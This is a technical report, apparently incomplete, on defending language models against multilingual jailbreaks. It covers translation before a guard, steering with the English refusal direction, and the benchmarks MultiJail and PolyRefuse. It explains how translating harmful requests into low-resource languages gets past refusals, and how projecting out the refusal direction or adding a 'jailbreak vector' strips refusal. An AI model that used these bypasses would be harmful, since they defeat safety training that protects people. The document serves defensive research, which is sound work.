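# Defending language models against multilingual jailbreaks at inference time: translation, steering and removal of language components

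## Why a model refuses a request in English and answers it in another language

A multilingual jailbreak is a harmful request that a language model refuses in English but answers when someone asks in another language. Making one takes no technical skill, since a free translation service is enough. Developers train chat models to decline requests for help with crime or violence, but that training carries over unevenly to other languages, and least well to those with little text on the web. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) measured the gap in three open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B) across 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones.

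A high-resource language here makes up more than 1% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and a low-resource language makes up less than 0.1%. The low-resource languages in this study are Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. Crawl share is a proxy for each language's share of a model's training data, which developers rarely disclose. Refusal rates also varied widely between models. In the low-resource group, Gemma refused 70.3% of harmful requests and Qwen only 28.8%. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4%. All three models still answered most ordinary requests in these languages, so a general failure to follow instructions does not explain the gap.

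Deng, Zhang and colleagues documented the same pattern in ChatGPT and GPT-4 three years earlier, in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023). Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 frontier model from Anthropic, responded harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful requests, with minimal differences across seven languages, according to *Section 8* of a third-party summary of Anthropic's safety report. However, none of the seven languages (Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian) is low-resource by the criterion above.

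Deng and colleagues attribute this behavior to the two stages of training. A model learns its languages in the first stage, from enormous amounts of web text. Safety training comes afterwards, and most work on it has concentrated on English. The model can therefore write a competent answer in Swahili without having learned to refuse harmful requests in that language. This explanation leaves open whether the model fails to detect that the Swahili request is harmful or detects the harm and answers anyway, and the two failures look the same from the outside.

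### MultiJail and PolyRefuse

Much of the evidence on defences comes from two sets of test requests. Deng and colleagues built the first, MultiJail, from 315 harmful requests in English, 15 from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 300 from a collection of people's attempts to provoke Anthropic's models into harmful output. Native speakers translated the requests into Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, and other native speakers checked a sample. Deng and colleagues then translated each model's answers back into English and had GPT-4 label them safe, unsafe or invalid (incoherent or irrelevant).

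GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 0.95% of the English requests and 10.16% of those in the three low-resource languages, compared with 0.63% and 14.92% for ChatGPT. These rates are for a user who writes in one language, but an attacker can try several. When Deng and colleagues counted a request as successful if any of its nine translations drew an unsafe answer, the rate rose to 27.30% for GPT-4 and 44.76% for ChatGPT.

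PolyRefuse is larger than MultiJail and was cheaper to build. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced it to test whether the internal signal behind refusal carries over between languages. Wang, Wang and colleagues took harmful requests from three existing English collections and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and used Google Translate to translate them into 13 languages. Aziz and colleagues added nine more languages the same way. Their version has 572 harmful and 500 harmless test requests in each language, plus separate requests for fitting a defence. The harmless requests are important for checking whether a defence has begun to refuse everything, which can't be tested with MultiJail because it has none.

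The obvious weakness of PolyRefuse is its use of machine translation. Both teams checked the translations by translating the requests back into English and scoring how close they were in meaning to the originals, with a maximum score of 100. For Yoruba, Wang and colleagues got 72 and Aziz and colleagues got about 92. The two checks covered different portions of the data, but such a wide gap suggests that the score is only a rough guide to translation quality. It also doesn't measure whether a Yoruba speaker would phrase the request that way.

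The other weakness, which human translation does not fix, is that every request in both sets was first written in English. Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026) point out in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* that communities differ in what they count as harmful, so a translated English list will miss requests that are harmful only locally.

### Activations and shared meaning

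Three of the four families of defence work on the model's internals. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vector passes through a few dozen layers. Each layer computes a result from the vector and adds it back in, and the running sum is called the residual stream. Its value for a given token at a given layer is called an activation. The last layer's activation determines the next token.

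There is decent evidence that a request and its translation produce related activations, at least for well-resourced languages. Without that relation, nothing learned from English would be useful in a language such as Khmer. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) decoded the activations at intermediate layers as if each were already the final one, a technique known as the logit lens. When Llama-3.1-70B wrote a French sentence about a boat on a calm lake, the English words "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in the intermediate layers before the model produced the French words. This did not happen with small grammatical words. The frequency also depends on the model. For Mandarin text, English words appeared first for 71% of generated words in Gemma-2-27B but 41% in Aya-23-35B, which its developers trained on many more languages.

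The same authors also looked at where models store facts. Asked for the capital of a country in different languages, a model drew on similar layers each time. They then blended the activation for "the capital of Canada" with the one for its Dutch translation. Accuracy held up across blends of this kind, and what changed was the language of the answer. This is roughly what one would see if an activation were a sum of two parts,

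activation = (what the text says) + (which language it is in)

and the second part is what this report calls the language component.

The separation isn't complete. Schut and colleagues also computed vectors that push a model toward a topic, one per language. The vectors were similar across languages, especially in the early middle layers, but each also had a language-specific part. Vectors computed from English worked better than those computed from the language the model was writing in, so the shared space leans toward English, which is useful for anyone hoping to reuse English safety training. However, the study tested only English, French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, all high-resource on the Common Crawl measure, so it doesn't establish that Yoruba shares the space equally well.

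### The refusal direction

Within that space, refusal has a surprisingly simple signature. Andy Arditi and colleagues described it for English in 2024, and both PolyRefuse teams follow their recipe. Run a batch of harmful requests through the model and average the activations at one layer, at a token near the end of the prompt. Do the same with harmless requests. Then subtract:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

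The result is called the refusal direction, though Aziz and colleagues call theirs a harmfulness direction. Every layer and token position yields a candidate direction. Wang and colleagues first discarded candidates whose removal disturbed the model's other behaviour too much, then kept the one whose removal most reduced refusal.

After rescaling r to length one, there are two basic things to do with it. Writing h for an activation and r·h for the dot product (multiply matching entries and sum them), they are

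- adding: h becomes h + a·r, where the number a sets the strength;
- projecting out: h becomes h − r(r·h), which deletes whatever part of h lies along r.

A two-dimensional example illustrates both. Suppose the activations of harmful requests average (5, 5) and those of harmless ones average (2, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit-length direction is r = (0.6, 0.8). An activation's score along r is 0.6 times its first entry plus 0.8 times its second, so harmful requests score 7 on average and harmless ones 2. Suppose the model refuses anything scoring above 5, though real models have no such sharp cut-off. Suppose, finally, that a harmful request in a low-resource language has the activation (4, 2).

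| Activation | Coordinates | Score along r | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, as it arrives | (4, 2) | 4.0 | answered |
| Same request after adding 2·r | (5.2, 3.6) | 6.0 | refused |
| Same request after projecting out r | (1.6, −1.2) | 0 | answered |
| Harmless request, as it arrives | (3, 2) | 3.4 | answered |
| Same harmless request after adding 2·r | (4.2, 3.6) | 5.4 | refused |

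Adding r to the activation repairs the failure to refuse, and projecting r out makes it worse. Neither changes the part of the activation at right angles to r, which in a real model holds nearly everything else about the request. Adding the same amount to every request raises every score equally, so it cannot widen the gap between harmful and harmless requests. In the last two rows, the two requests are still 0.6 apart, and the model now refuses both.

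The direction does control refusal in real models. When Wang and colleagues projected it out of Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal rate on harmful English requests fell from 99% to 2%, while the score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell only from 68.5 to 68.0. Projecting out two other candidate vectors left the refusal rate at 100% and 55% and lowered the MMLU score more.

### Counting refusals

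The worked example also shows why a model can't be judged only by its *harmful refusal*, the share of harmful requests it refuses. A model that refuses every request scores 100% on this measure but is useless. *Harmless refusal*, the share of harmless requests refused, reveals this problem. Subtracting harmless refusal from harmful refusal gives *selectivity*, in percentage points. Aziz and colleagues' figures for Qwen, before any defence, show how misleading harmful refusal can be on its own.

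| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful refusal (%) | Harmless refusal (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.5 | 0.4 | 89.1 |
| Sinhala | 41.4 | 11.6 | 29.8 |
| Yoruba | 43.5 | 39.8 | 3.7 |
| Amharic | 4.4 | 5.4 | −1.0 |
| A model that refuses everything | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Judged by harmful refusal alone, Qwen looks slightly safer in Yoruba than in Sinhala, but it refuses Yoruba requests almost regardless of their content. Selectivity, the harmful refusal rate minus the harmless refusal rate, is 60 points both for a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and 30% of harmless ones and for a model that refuses 60% and 0%. A hospital and a chat application might reasonably prefer different models, so selectivity is best read alongside both rates.

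Some studies instead report the *compliance rate*, the share of harmful requests that the model answers. This rate and the harmful refusal rate should add up to 100%, and in English they nearly do. Gemma's compliance rate was 0.4% in Wang and colleagues' test, and its harmful refusal rate was 97.9% in Aziz and colleagues'. In Yoruba the figures are 56.6% and 66.6%, which add up to 123%, so they cannot both be right under one definition.

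Wang and colleagues translated the answers into English and graded them with WildGuard, a classifier for refusals and harmful content, whereas Aziz and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether each answer was a refusal. Aziz and colleagues also had people re-grade 600 of the answers in low-resource languages. GPT-4o-mini's grades differed from theirs on 45 answers, and in 32 of those it had counted a refusal where the people saw none. If anything, the 43.9% at the top of this section makes the models look safer than they are.

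A model writing in a language it handles poorly often produces text that neither refuses nor answers the request. Deng and colleagues label such output "invalid". *AfriGuard* (2026), which studies refusal in African languages, is stricter and gives no safety credit for empty or incoherent output merely because it contains nothing harmful. A study that reports only how often a model gave dangerous help will count these failures as safe behavior.

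Studies that examine activations rather than answers don't need a grader. They usually report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher along some direction in activation space than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance. A high AUC means that harmful and harmless requests can be told apart by the model's activations, whether or not the model refuses.

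Four approaches aim to close the gap in refusals between English and other languages with little or no new training data. One translates the request into English and runs the safety check on the translation. Another steers the activations toward the English refusal signal, either for every request or only when a classifier detects harm. A third removes or replaces the language component, and the last edits a small set of weights once and changes nothing while the model runs. Their proponents disagree about whether models detect harm in low-resource languages. How much the defences worsen the model for ordinary users is also disputed, as is whether they withstand deliberate attempts to break them.

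## Translating the request into English before the safety check

The simplest of the four defences leaves the model unchanged. A program translates each request into English, and a guard (a separate classifier that labels text safe or unsafe) checks the translation to determine whether the request reaches the model. *SEALGuard* (2025), a study of guards for Southeast Asian languages, explains that developers train and test most guards on English, so a guard can miss a request in Lao that it would block in English. Translating the request first gives the guard text in the language it handles best.

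An operator can translate requests without access to the model's activations or weights, so the approach works even with commercial models that customers can reach only through an interface. It also doesn't require anyone to collect harmful requests in languages such as Lao. When a developer improves the English guard, protection improves in every language the translator covers.

### Four places to put the translator

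In the simplest arrangement, the translation is used only for the safety check. A user writes in Swahili, the program translates the request into English, and the guard checks the translation. If the request passes, the model receives the original Swahili and answers in Swahili. The user never sees the translation, so a poor one affects the answer only if it changes the guard's verdict. *X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) presents a pipeline for 132 languages that can screen requests this way. One module identifies the language and sends English text straight to the guard, and a second module translates everything else first. The guard, a 3-billion-parameter model, writes a short assessment of the text before labelling it.

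In a round trip, the model sees only the English translation and answers in English, and the program translates the answer back into Swahili. The model's own English safety training then applies in addition to the guard's. Results from *AfriGuard* suggest how much this could help. GPT-5.6 Sol scored several models' replies to prompts in ten African languages and to the same prompts in English. For handling safety and risk, Llama 3.1 8B scored 32.2 out of 100 in the African languages and 76.0 in English. Gemma 4 31B scored 68.5 and 87.5, while GPT-5.6 Luna had little room to improve, with 96.7 and 98.8. Llama's score for linguistic quality was 8.4 in the African languages and 74.1 in English.

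Those gains are upper limits, because the English prompts were the originals and so contained no translation errors. Grok 3 wrote them in English, Google Translate translated them into the African languages, and native speakers corrected the translations. The English replies weren't translated back either. A real system would have to translate every request into English and every reply back into the user's language, and any errors would also affect people who asked for nothing dangerous.

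A model can also translate the request itself before it decides. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) tested a version of this on toxic text such as abusive comments. Llama 3.1 8B labelled each text either directly or after translating it into English. Translating first was more accurate in six of the seven languages that the study classes as low-resource, based on how many documents each has in the web collection FineWeb2. Across all 17 languages, the advantage was narrow. Because the same model translated and labelled the texts, the gain can't have come from better knowledge of the language. Llama seems to have understood more of these texts than its direct labels reflected.

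The remaining option is to check a translation of the reply. A reply that contains working instructions is explicit, even if the request looked innocent. But the operator must hold the reply back until the check finishes. In a round trip, the reply already exists in English, so the check needs no further translation.

### How accurate the translation has to be

An illustrative calculation shows that a translator can be fairly poor and still be useful. Suppose that 90% of harmful requests keep their meaning in translation, and that the English guard catches 95% of those and 20% of the garbled rest. The pipeline then catches

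0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.875,

or 87.5% of harmful requests. Compare this with a check in the original language that catches 44%, which is about how often the three models in Aziz and colleagues' study refused harmful requests in low-resource languages. If p is the share of requests that keep their meaning, translation wins whenever

0.95p + 0.20(1 − p) > 0.44,

which works out to p > 0.32. The translator could garble two requests in three and still come out ahead.

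That threshold is too generous because it ignores false alarms. Garbled text no longer shows whether the original request was harmful, so the guard will flag about 20% of it whether the request was harmful or not. Suppose also that both checks flag 5% of the harmless requests they can read.

| Share keeping its meaning (%) | Harmful requests caught (%) | Harmless requests flagged (%) | Selectivity (points) |
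|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 87.5 | 6.5 | 81.0 |
| 60 | 65.0 | 11.0 | 54.0 |
| 32 | 44.0 | 15.2 | 28.8 |
| Check in the original language | 44.0 | 5.0 | 39.0 |

At 32%, the pipeline catches as many harmful requests as the alternative but flags three times as many harmless ones. It matches the alternative's selectivity at about 43%, which is still a low standard.

The calculation also weights every miss equally, which probably makes translation look worse than it is. If the translator handles a request poorly, the model may too, and then the attacker gets nothing useful. A miss is dangerous when the model handles Yoruba better than the translator does.

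### Comparisons with guards that read the original language

*Translate, then Detect* has the broadest direct comparison of off-the-shelf classifiers on original text and on its English translation. It covers ten datasets in 17 languages, all written and labelled by people. For 16 of the languages, there was a classifier that could process the original text but had been trained on data from a different source, which is the usual situation in practice. Translation gave a higher AUC (where 0.5 is chance) in 13 of those 16.

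| Language | FineWeb2 documents (millions) | AUC on the original | AUC on the translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 605 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Turkish | 89 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Levantine Arabic | 58 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Ukrainian | 48 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Thai | 36 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Hindi | 21 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Malayalam | 3.4 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Telugu | 2.8 | 0.43 | 0.49 |

In four of the 13 wins (Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu), both AUCs are below 0.5, so neither method worked. The data for those four languages and Hindi come from a single collection of abusive comments, and all five scored below chance. Hindi is a major language, so the problem may be the collection or its labels. The other nine wins are all in languages with at least 36 million documents.

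The comparison also favours translation by giving it more chances of a high score by luck. For each language, *Translate, then Detect* reports the best result from several classifiers on the untranslated text, but the best result from several combinations of translator and classifier on the translated text. When the same classifier was used for both, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages.

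Translation beat a classifier trained on matching data in three of the seven languages that had one. One of the three was Amharic, the only language in the study that Aziz and colleagues also class as low-resource. The AUC there was 0.99 with translation and 0.88 with the classifier trained on Amharic data. This result is encouraging but odd, because the benefit of translation otherwise grew with the amount of text available in a language and the quality of the translator. If that trend holds, translation helps least in low-resource languages, where the need is greatest.

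X-Guard's results are more relevant to jailbreaks. Upadhayay and Behzadan took 500 replies from a model without safety training, translated them into 132 languages and had their pipeline label each one safe or unsafe. Accuracy was 97.2% in English and 70.4% across all the languages. The guard is the same in both cases, so nearly all of the 27-point drop must come from translation. Upadhayay and Behzadan traced the low scores in several languages to specific translation failures.

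The X-Guard pipeline was more accurate than the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, Meta's multilingual guard, in German, Hindi, Portuguese and Thai, but less accurate in French, Italian and Spanish. In Hindi, X-Guard scored 85.0% and Llama Guard 72.8%; in French, X-Guard scored 70.4% and Llama Guard 87.2%. Llama Guard officially supports all seven languages, and none is low-resource on the Common Crawl measure, so the comparison provides little evidence of how either system performs in Khmer or Yoruba.

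The alternative to translating is to train a guard that processes many languages directly. Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, did this for 100 languages with a model of only half a billion parameters. They sorted the languages into eight groups by how similarly an existing multilingual model represents them. They then picked 13 well-resourced languages, one or two from each group, and trained the guard on safety data translated into them. They hoped that what the guard learned from Hindi, for example, would carry over to Marathi and Sinhala.

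CREST largely kept its English performance in the 11 languages that Bansal and Mishra call low-resource. Its average F1 over six test sets was 86.3 in English and between 82.6 and 86.3 in those languages. They count Thai as low-resource, along with Hausa, Pashto and Sinhala, but Swahili as high-resource.

F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are harmful with the share of harmful texts that the guard flags. F1 can be high despite many false alarms. For example, a guard that flags everything scores 67 on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts. The non-English tests were also machine translations of English ones, a weakness they share with PolyRefuse.

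Bansal and Mishra have one set of texts written for Indian languages, IndicSafe, which gives the closest result to a direct comparison between the two approaches. CREST, the trained multilingual guard, scored 81.8 on the original texts and 84.9 on English versions of them. WalledGuard, a guard of similar size that handles only English, scored 88.1 on the English versions. An English guard with a translator in front of it would have beaten CREST by about six points if its translations had been as good as those English versions. Bansal and Mishra don't say how they obtained the English versions.

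*AfriGuard* supplies prompts about African situations, informed by local experts' priorities and checked by native speakers. Existing guards did badly on them. Nearly half scored a weighted F1 (an average over the safe and unsafe classes) of 53.1 or less in the African languages, where a coin toss would score about 50. Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harmful prompts, while the other guards tended to flag harmless ones. Translation might therefore help the first two catch more harmful prompts and the others raise fewer false alarms.

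*AfriGuard* also has the best evidence that translation may be unnecessary. AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, a general-purpose model with extra training on African languages, averaged 90.6 on the untranslated prompts. A smaller model from the same family did slightly better in the African languages than in English. The AfriGuard team also trained a guard with 270 million parameters that was competitive with much larger ones, though it did better in English. Its training data came from the same project as the test, which surely helped. Checking the original prompt can therefore work very well in a language that has a well-adapted model, but most languages don't have one yet.

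None of these four studies compares a translator plus an English guard with a trained multilingual guard on harmful requests in low-resource languages and reports false alarm rates for both. That comparison is the most important evidence missing from the case for translation. *Translate, then Detect* comes closest in design, but it tests toxic comments and reports no false alarm rates. X-Guard's direct comparison covers only languages that Llama Guard supports.

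### When only part of the input changes language

Guards increasingly check actions as well as text. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email or a bank account, may have a guard that approves or blocks each step. The guard reads the user's instruction, a record of the agent's actions so far and the agent's proposed action. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, asked whether the language of the instruction affects the guard's decision.

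They took 1,220 steps with known labels, 868 safe and 352 unsafe, and translated only the user's instruction into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. With everything else identical, any change in a guard's verdict beyond its usual noise had to come from the language. They measured that noise by slightly changing the spacing of the English instruction. They also reworded the English instruction in six ways to separate the effect of a new language from that of new wording.

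Translation changed the largest share of verdicts, 12.1%, for ShieldAgent, a guard built for agents, on Swahili. Among the nine guards below 13 billion parameters, the average share of changed verdicts, after subtracting noise, rose from 1.5 percentage points in French to 4.4 in Amharic. A changed verdict isn't always worse, and ShieldAgent blocked fewer safe steps in every language with translation.

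Other guards became less accurate, in ways that depended on their size. Every statistically significant fall in recall, the share of unsafe steps that a guard blocks, was in a guard below 10 billion parameters. The largest was 7.4 points, for Nemotron Nano 9B in Amharic. Guards between 12 and 30 billion parameters tended instead to block more safe steps. Nemotron 3.5 30B, for example, blocked 5 points more of them in Amharic than in English. The strongest commercial models changed little, although Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested Claude Sonnet 5 only in German, French and Turkish. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts even with the instruction removed, so translating the instruction could not help it.

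This experiment's results are fairly encouraging for the defence, but only by inference, because the experiment translates out of English and the defence translates into it. A faithful English translation of a Turkish instruction amounts to a reworded English instruction, and rewording did less damage than a change of language. Rewording changed at most 1.4 points of any general-purpose guard's verdicts beyond noise. The purpose-built guards were more sensitive, but even ShieldAgent's verdicts changed by 3.5 points under rewording, compared with 7.7 under translation. An operator with a small guard would probably do well to translate instructions into English first.

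The additional changes clustered on steps where the agent's own reasoning restated the instruction in English. Demirkiran and Ernstberger take this as a sign that guards react to a mismatch between the instruction and the rest of the record. If so, translating only the instruction could create the same mismatch in reverse, with an English instruction beside an agent's Turkish notes. It would be safer to translate everything the guard reads. A good average can also hide large effects on individual instructions. With one Turkish instruction, the share of steps that a guard blocked rose from 12% to 92%.

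### Whether harmful intent survives translation

Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, object to this approach, arguing that translation can alter or lose the intent that the safety check depends on. They prefer a single edit to the model's weights. They raise the objection in their review of earlier methods and give no figure for how often this happens.

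There is some evidence for this elsewhere, most clearly X-Guard's 27-point drop. Bansal and Mishra, who used GPT-4.1 for most of their low-resource translations, write that even the best systems struggle with such languages. Upadhayay and Behzadan say their pipeline handles native slang and culture-specific harm poorly.

Translators have improved since mBART-50, the 2020 model on which X-Guard's translator is based. mBART-50 covered about 50 languages, and Upadhayay and Behzadan extended it to 132 with limited data. On BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a reference, the extended model reached 39.7 in the languages that mBART-50 already covered and 19.1 in the others. An operator in 2026 would not choose it. The 70.4% accuracy was therefore achieved with a weak translator, and by the arithmetic above even a weak one may be worth having.

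There is little direct evidence on current translators. Demirkiran and Ernstberger used Gemini 3.8 Flash to translate 58 English instructions into both Swahili and Amharic. Four of the Amharic translations needed repair, and none of the Swahili ones did. But the translator had up to three attempts to pass automatic checks, and the reviewers worked from translations back into English, which can hide errors. The instructions were also ordinary errands involving banking, travel and office work, without the euphemism or slang that a harmful request may use. And they were translated from English, whereas this defense translates into English. The result makes it plausible that a plainly worded harmful request in Swahili would keep its meaning in translation, but it doesn't show this for slang or for languages with less available text than Amharic.

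Even with a perfect translation, a guard will miss a dangerous remark if it has not learned why the remark is dangerous in a particular region. Bansal and Mishra tested several guards on Cultural Kaleidoscope, a collection labeled according to local norms about what is harmful. WalledGuard's F1 was 67.4 on this collection, compared with 88.1 on the English versions of IndicSafe, and Llama Guard's was 26.9, compared with 82.2.

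Safety-trained language models are now among the best translators, but they sometimes refuse to translate harmful text because their developers trained them to avoid it. *Translate, then Detect* found such refusals in Llama 3.1 8B. Further training on translation examples reduced the refusals in every language, and the retrained model translated every text in a sample that human annotators checked. However, detection improved mostly in high-resource languages.

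Some newer models still refuse to process unsafe prompts. When AfriGuard tested judges for its evaluation, Gemini 3.8 Flash failed to return a judgment on 5% of the unsafe prompts in English and 36% of those in African languages. Claude Fable 5 failed on 63% and 71%, and GPT-5.6 Sol on almost none. Judging is a different task from translating, but a pipeline that relies on a model for either needs a rule for when the model returns no answer. The sensible rule is to treat a refusal as a warning and hold the request. Gemini never failed on a safe prompt in that test, so for a model like it the rule would rarely affect ordinary users. Claude Fable 5 failed on 11% of the safe prompts in African languages, so the rule would hold about one in nine harmless requests in those languages.

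## Adding the English refusal direction to activations in other languages

Steering uses the model's English safety training without translating the request from, say, Swahili or Thai. While the model reads the request, a multiple of the English refusal direction is added to the activations at one layer, pushing them toward the state in which the model refuses in English. This takes a few lines of code and no translator, second model or data in the user's language. Unlike translation, it requires access to the activations, so only model developers and operators of open-weight models can use it.

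Basic steering is unconditional. It adds the English refusal direction equally to the activations for every request, harmful or not. (A refinement uses a classifier to decide which requests to steer.) Unconditional steering therefore works only if the English direction triggers refusal in other languages and adding it doesn't affect responses to ordinary requests. There is much more evidence on the first condition than on the second.

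### One direction across 14 languages

Wang and colleagues made the strongest case that the English refusal direction applies to other languages. They computed a refusal direction in each of 14 languages and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarities were consistently high at the layer and token where the directions work best (around layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B), so the directions are close to parallel.

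If the English and Thai refusal directions both have length one and their cosine similarity is c, adding a times the English direction raises a request's score along the Thai direction by a·c. At c = 0.9, this is 90% of the increase from adding a times the Thai direction itself, and nobody has to collect harmful requests in Thai. At c = 0, the Thai score doesn't change.

When Wang and colleagues projected the English direction out, compliance with harmful requests rose sharply in the languages where the models had been refusing. It rose even in Yoruba, where Gemma-2-9B went from answering 57% of harmful requests to answering 87%. Refusal in these languages evidently depends on a vector computed from English text alone, which is evidence that the parallel directions are not just a by-product of something else that drives refusal.

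They then tested whether adding the refusal direction makes models refuse harmful requests, which is what a defender needs. They computed a direction for each of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B from 128 harmful and 128 harmless English requests, and added it at a single layer to the activation of every token. On 572 harmful requests per language, with WildGuard as the judge, compliance fell to near zero in most languages, and to exactly 0% in most languages for Gemma. Directions from German and Thai worked about as well as the English one, so English seems useful here only as a language in which the models reliably refuse.

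Yoruba was the exception, as Gemma still complied with 28% of harmful requests after adding the English direction, down from 58%. Wang and colleagues suggest that refusal is hard to induce in a language for which the model never learned safety behaviour.

How impressive "near zero" is depends on the starting point, and several of the starting points were already low.

| Compliance before steering (%) | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
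|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| Arabic | 6.1 | 16.3 | 3.8 |
| Chinese | 11.9 | 14.9 | 3.1 |
| Thai | 10.0 | 21.0 | 4.5 |
| Japanese | 25.0 | 22.2 | 5.4 |
| Korean | 29.2 | 23.4 | 7.9 |
| Yoruba | 82.9 | 74.0 | 56.6 |

Before steering, Gemma answered fewer than 8% of harmful requests in every language but Yoruba, so reducing that rate to zero was a small gain. The other two models' improvements in Japanese and Korean are stronger evidence for the method, but both languages have plenty of text on the web. Of the 14 languages, only Yoruba is low-resource by the Common Crawl criterion that Aziz and colleagues use, and the method only partly worked there.

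The bigger gap in the evidence concerns harmless requests. Wang and colleagues report the effect of adding the direction on harmful requests only, and they write that they did not evaluate any concrete defence. There is reason to worry about what they would have found. Adding the whole refusal direction, before rescaling, to the average harmless request produces

mean(harmless) + [mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)] = mean(harmful),

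which is exactly the average activation of a harmful request. A smaller push moves the harmless request only part of the way, and it also does less for the harmful request that the model was about to answer. Whether a usable strength exists in between is an empirical matter that the near-zero compliance rates don't settle.

A second vector in the same study may suit a defender better. Wang and colleagues split the harmful requests into those the model refused and those it answered, and took the difference between the two groups' mean activations. Adding this "jailbreak vector" to refused requests made the model answer 20–70% of them, and subtracting it from answered requests made the model refuse nearly all of them. Because both groups are harmful, the vector should carry less of the general difference between harmful and harmless topics, such as weapons and cooking. But computing it requires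 a set of successful jailbreaks, and its effect on harmless requests is also unknown.

Liang and colleagues got a similar result with a different technique, which makes it less likely that the transfer is specific to one method. They identified individual neurons (single entries in a layer's output) that support refusal in English and multiplied their values by a number greater than one. This made harmful responses less frequent in several other languages. Unlike adding, multiplying leaves a value of zero unchanged, so these neurons must already have been at least somewhat active on requests in those languages.

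### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only exception among 14 languages, and the cause could be specific to Yoruba. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, tested three more languages on Qwen2.5-14B: Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia with over a million speakers) and Tajik. She measured resources on a published scale from 0 to 5, based on the data available for language technology. On this scale, Bashkir and Tajik are in class 1, Yoruba is in class 2, and Belarusian is in class 3 with Thai.

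Ivanova used Google's commercial translation service to extend PolyRefuse to the new languages and followed the same procedure as Wang and colleagues, including the use of WildGuard.

| Language | Compliance before (%) | After adding the English direction (%) | Relative reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24.7 | 1 | 96 |
| Bashkir | 87.9 | 41 | 53 |
| Tajik | 92.0 | 43 | 53 |

In Belarusian, the method worked as well as in the better-resourced languages. In Bashkir and Tajik, it roughly halved compliance, as it had for Gemma in Yoruba (a 52% reduction). Steering removed more harmful answers in Bashkir and Tajik than in Belarusian because there were more to remove. But the model still answers 41% of harmful requests in Bashkir, compared with 4.9% in English, so it is not safe in Bashkir.

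The match between three languages and two models is suggestive, but it may be a coincidence. Ivanova worked with only one model. She checked the translations through Russian, Turkish and Farsi rather than as a native speaker, and was least confident about the Bashkir ones. Belarusian is also so close to Russian that the model's knowledge of Russian may partly explain the result. If so, a low-resource language with a well-resourced relative would be an easier case than one without.

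Ivanova's tests bear on whether a defender could do better with a direction computed from Bashkir or Tajik itself. Each test projected out one language's refusal direction and checked whether refusal collapsed. Removing the English or Belarusian direction raised compliance to at least 89% in all four languages. Removing the Bashkir direction barely changed compliance in English, which went from 4.9% to 5.9%, and made the model comply less often in Bashkir itself. Removing the Tajik direction left Tajik compliance at 92%.

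These two directions don't reliably change refusal in their own languages, which matter most to a defender. Ivanova concludes that they don't do so in any language, which is a little too strong. Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian and from 4.9% to 33.2% in English, far outside the margin of error. The Tajik direction apparently carries some of the refusal signal, mixed with a lot of other information.

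The recipe may be part of the reason. It discards harmful requests that the model shows no sign of refusing, so that the direction reflects actual refusals. In a language where the model answers 92% of harmful requests, few refusals remain to average, which is a practical argument for using the English direction instead.

Ivanova also found less alignment between the refusal directions of different languages. At layer 30, where the English direction works best in this model, only the Belarusian direction lined up with it. The Bashkir direction was nearly perpendicular to the English one, with a cosine similarity of about −0.01. By the arithmetic above, adding the English direction should leave a request's score along the Bashkir direction almost unchanged, yet it halved compliance in Bashkir.

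The Bashkir direction describes how activations for harmful and harmless Bashkir requests differ at layer 30. Steering relies on a direction that causes the model's later layers to produce a refusal, and those layers are the same for every language. Adding the English direction can therefore work even in a language whose own direction is poor. Measuring how well a language's harmful and harmless requests separate helps show whether the model recognises harm, but is a weaker guide to whether steering will work.

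When Ivanova compared directions across all layers, the Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one at around layers 35–40, and the Tajik direction at around layers 20–25. A related signal seems to exist in both languages, but at different depths. Wang and colleagues' method steers every language at the layer chosen for English, and part of the shortfall may come from this being the wrong layer for Bashkir and Tajik. An obvious next experiment would be to choose the layer separately for each language, though this would require some requests in that language.

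### How hard to push

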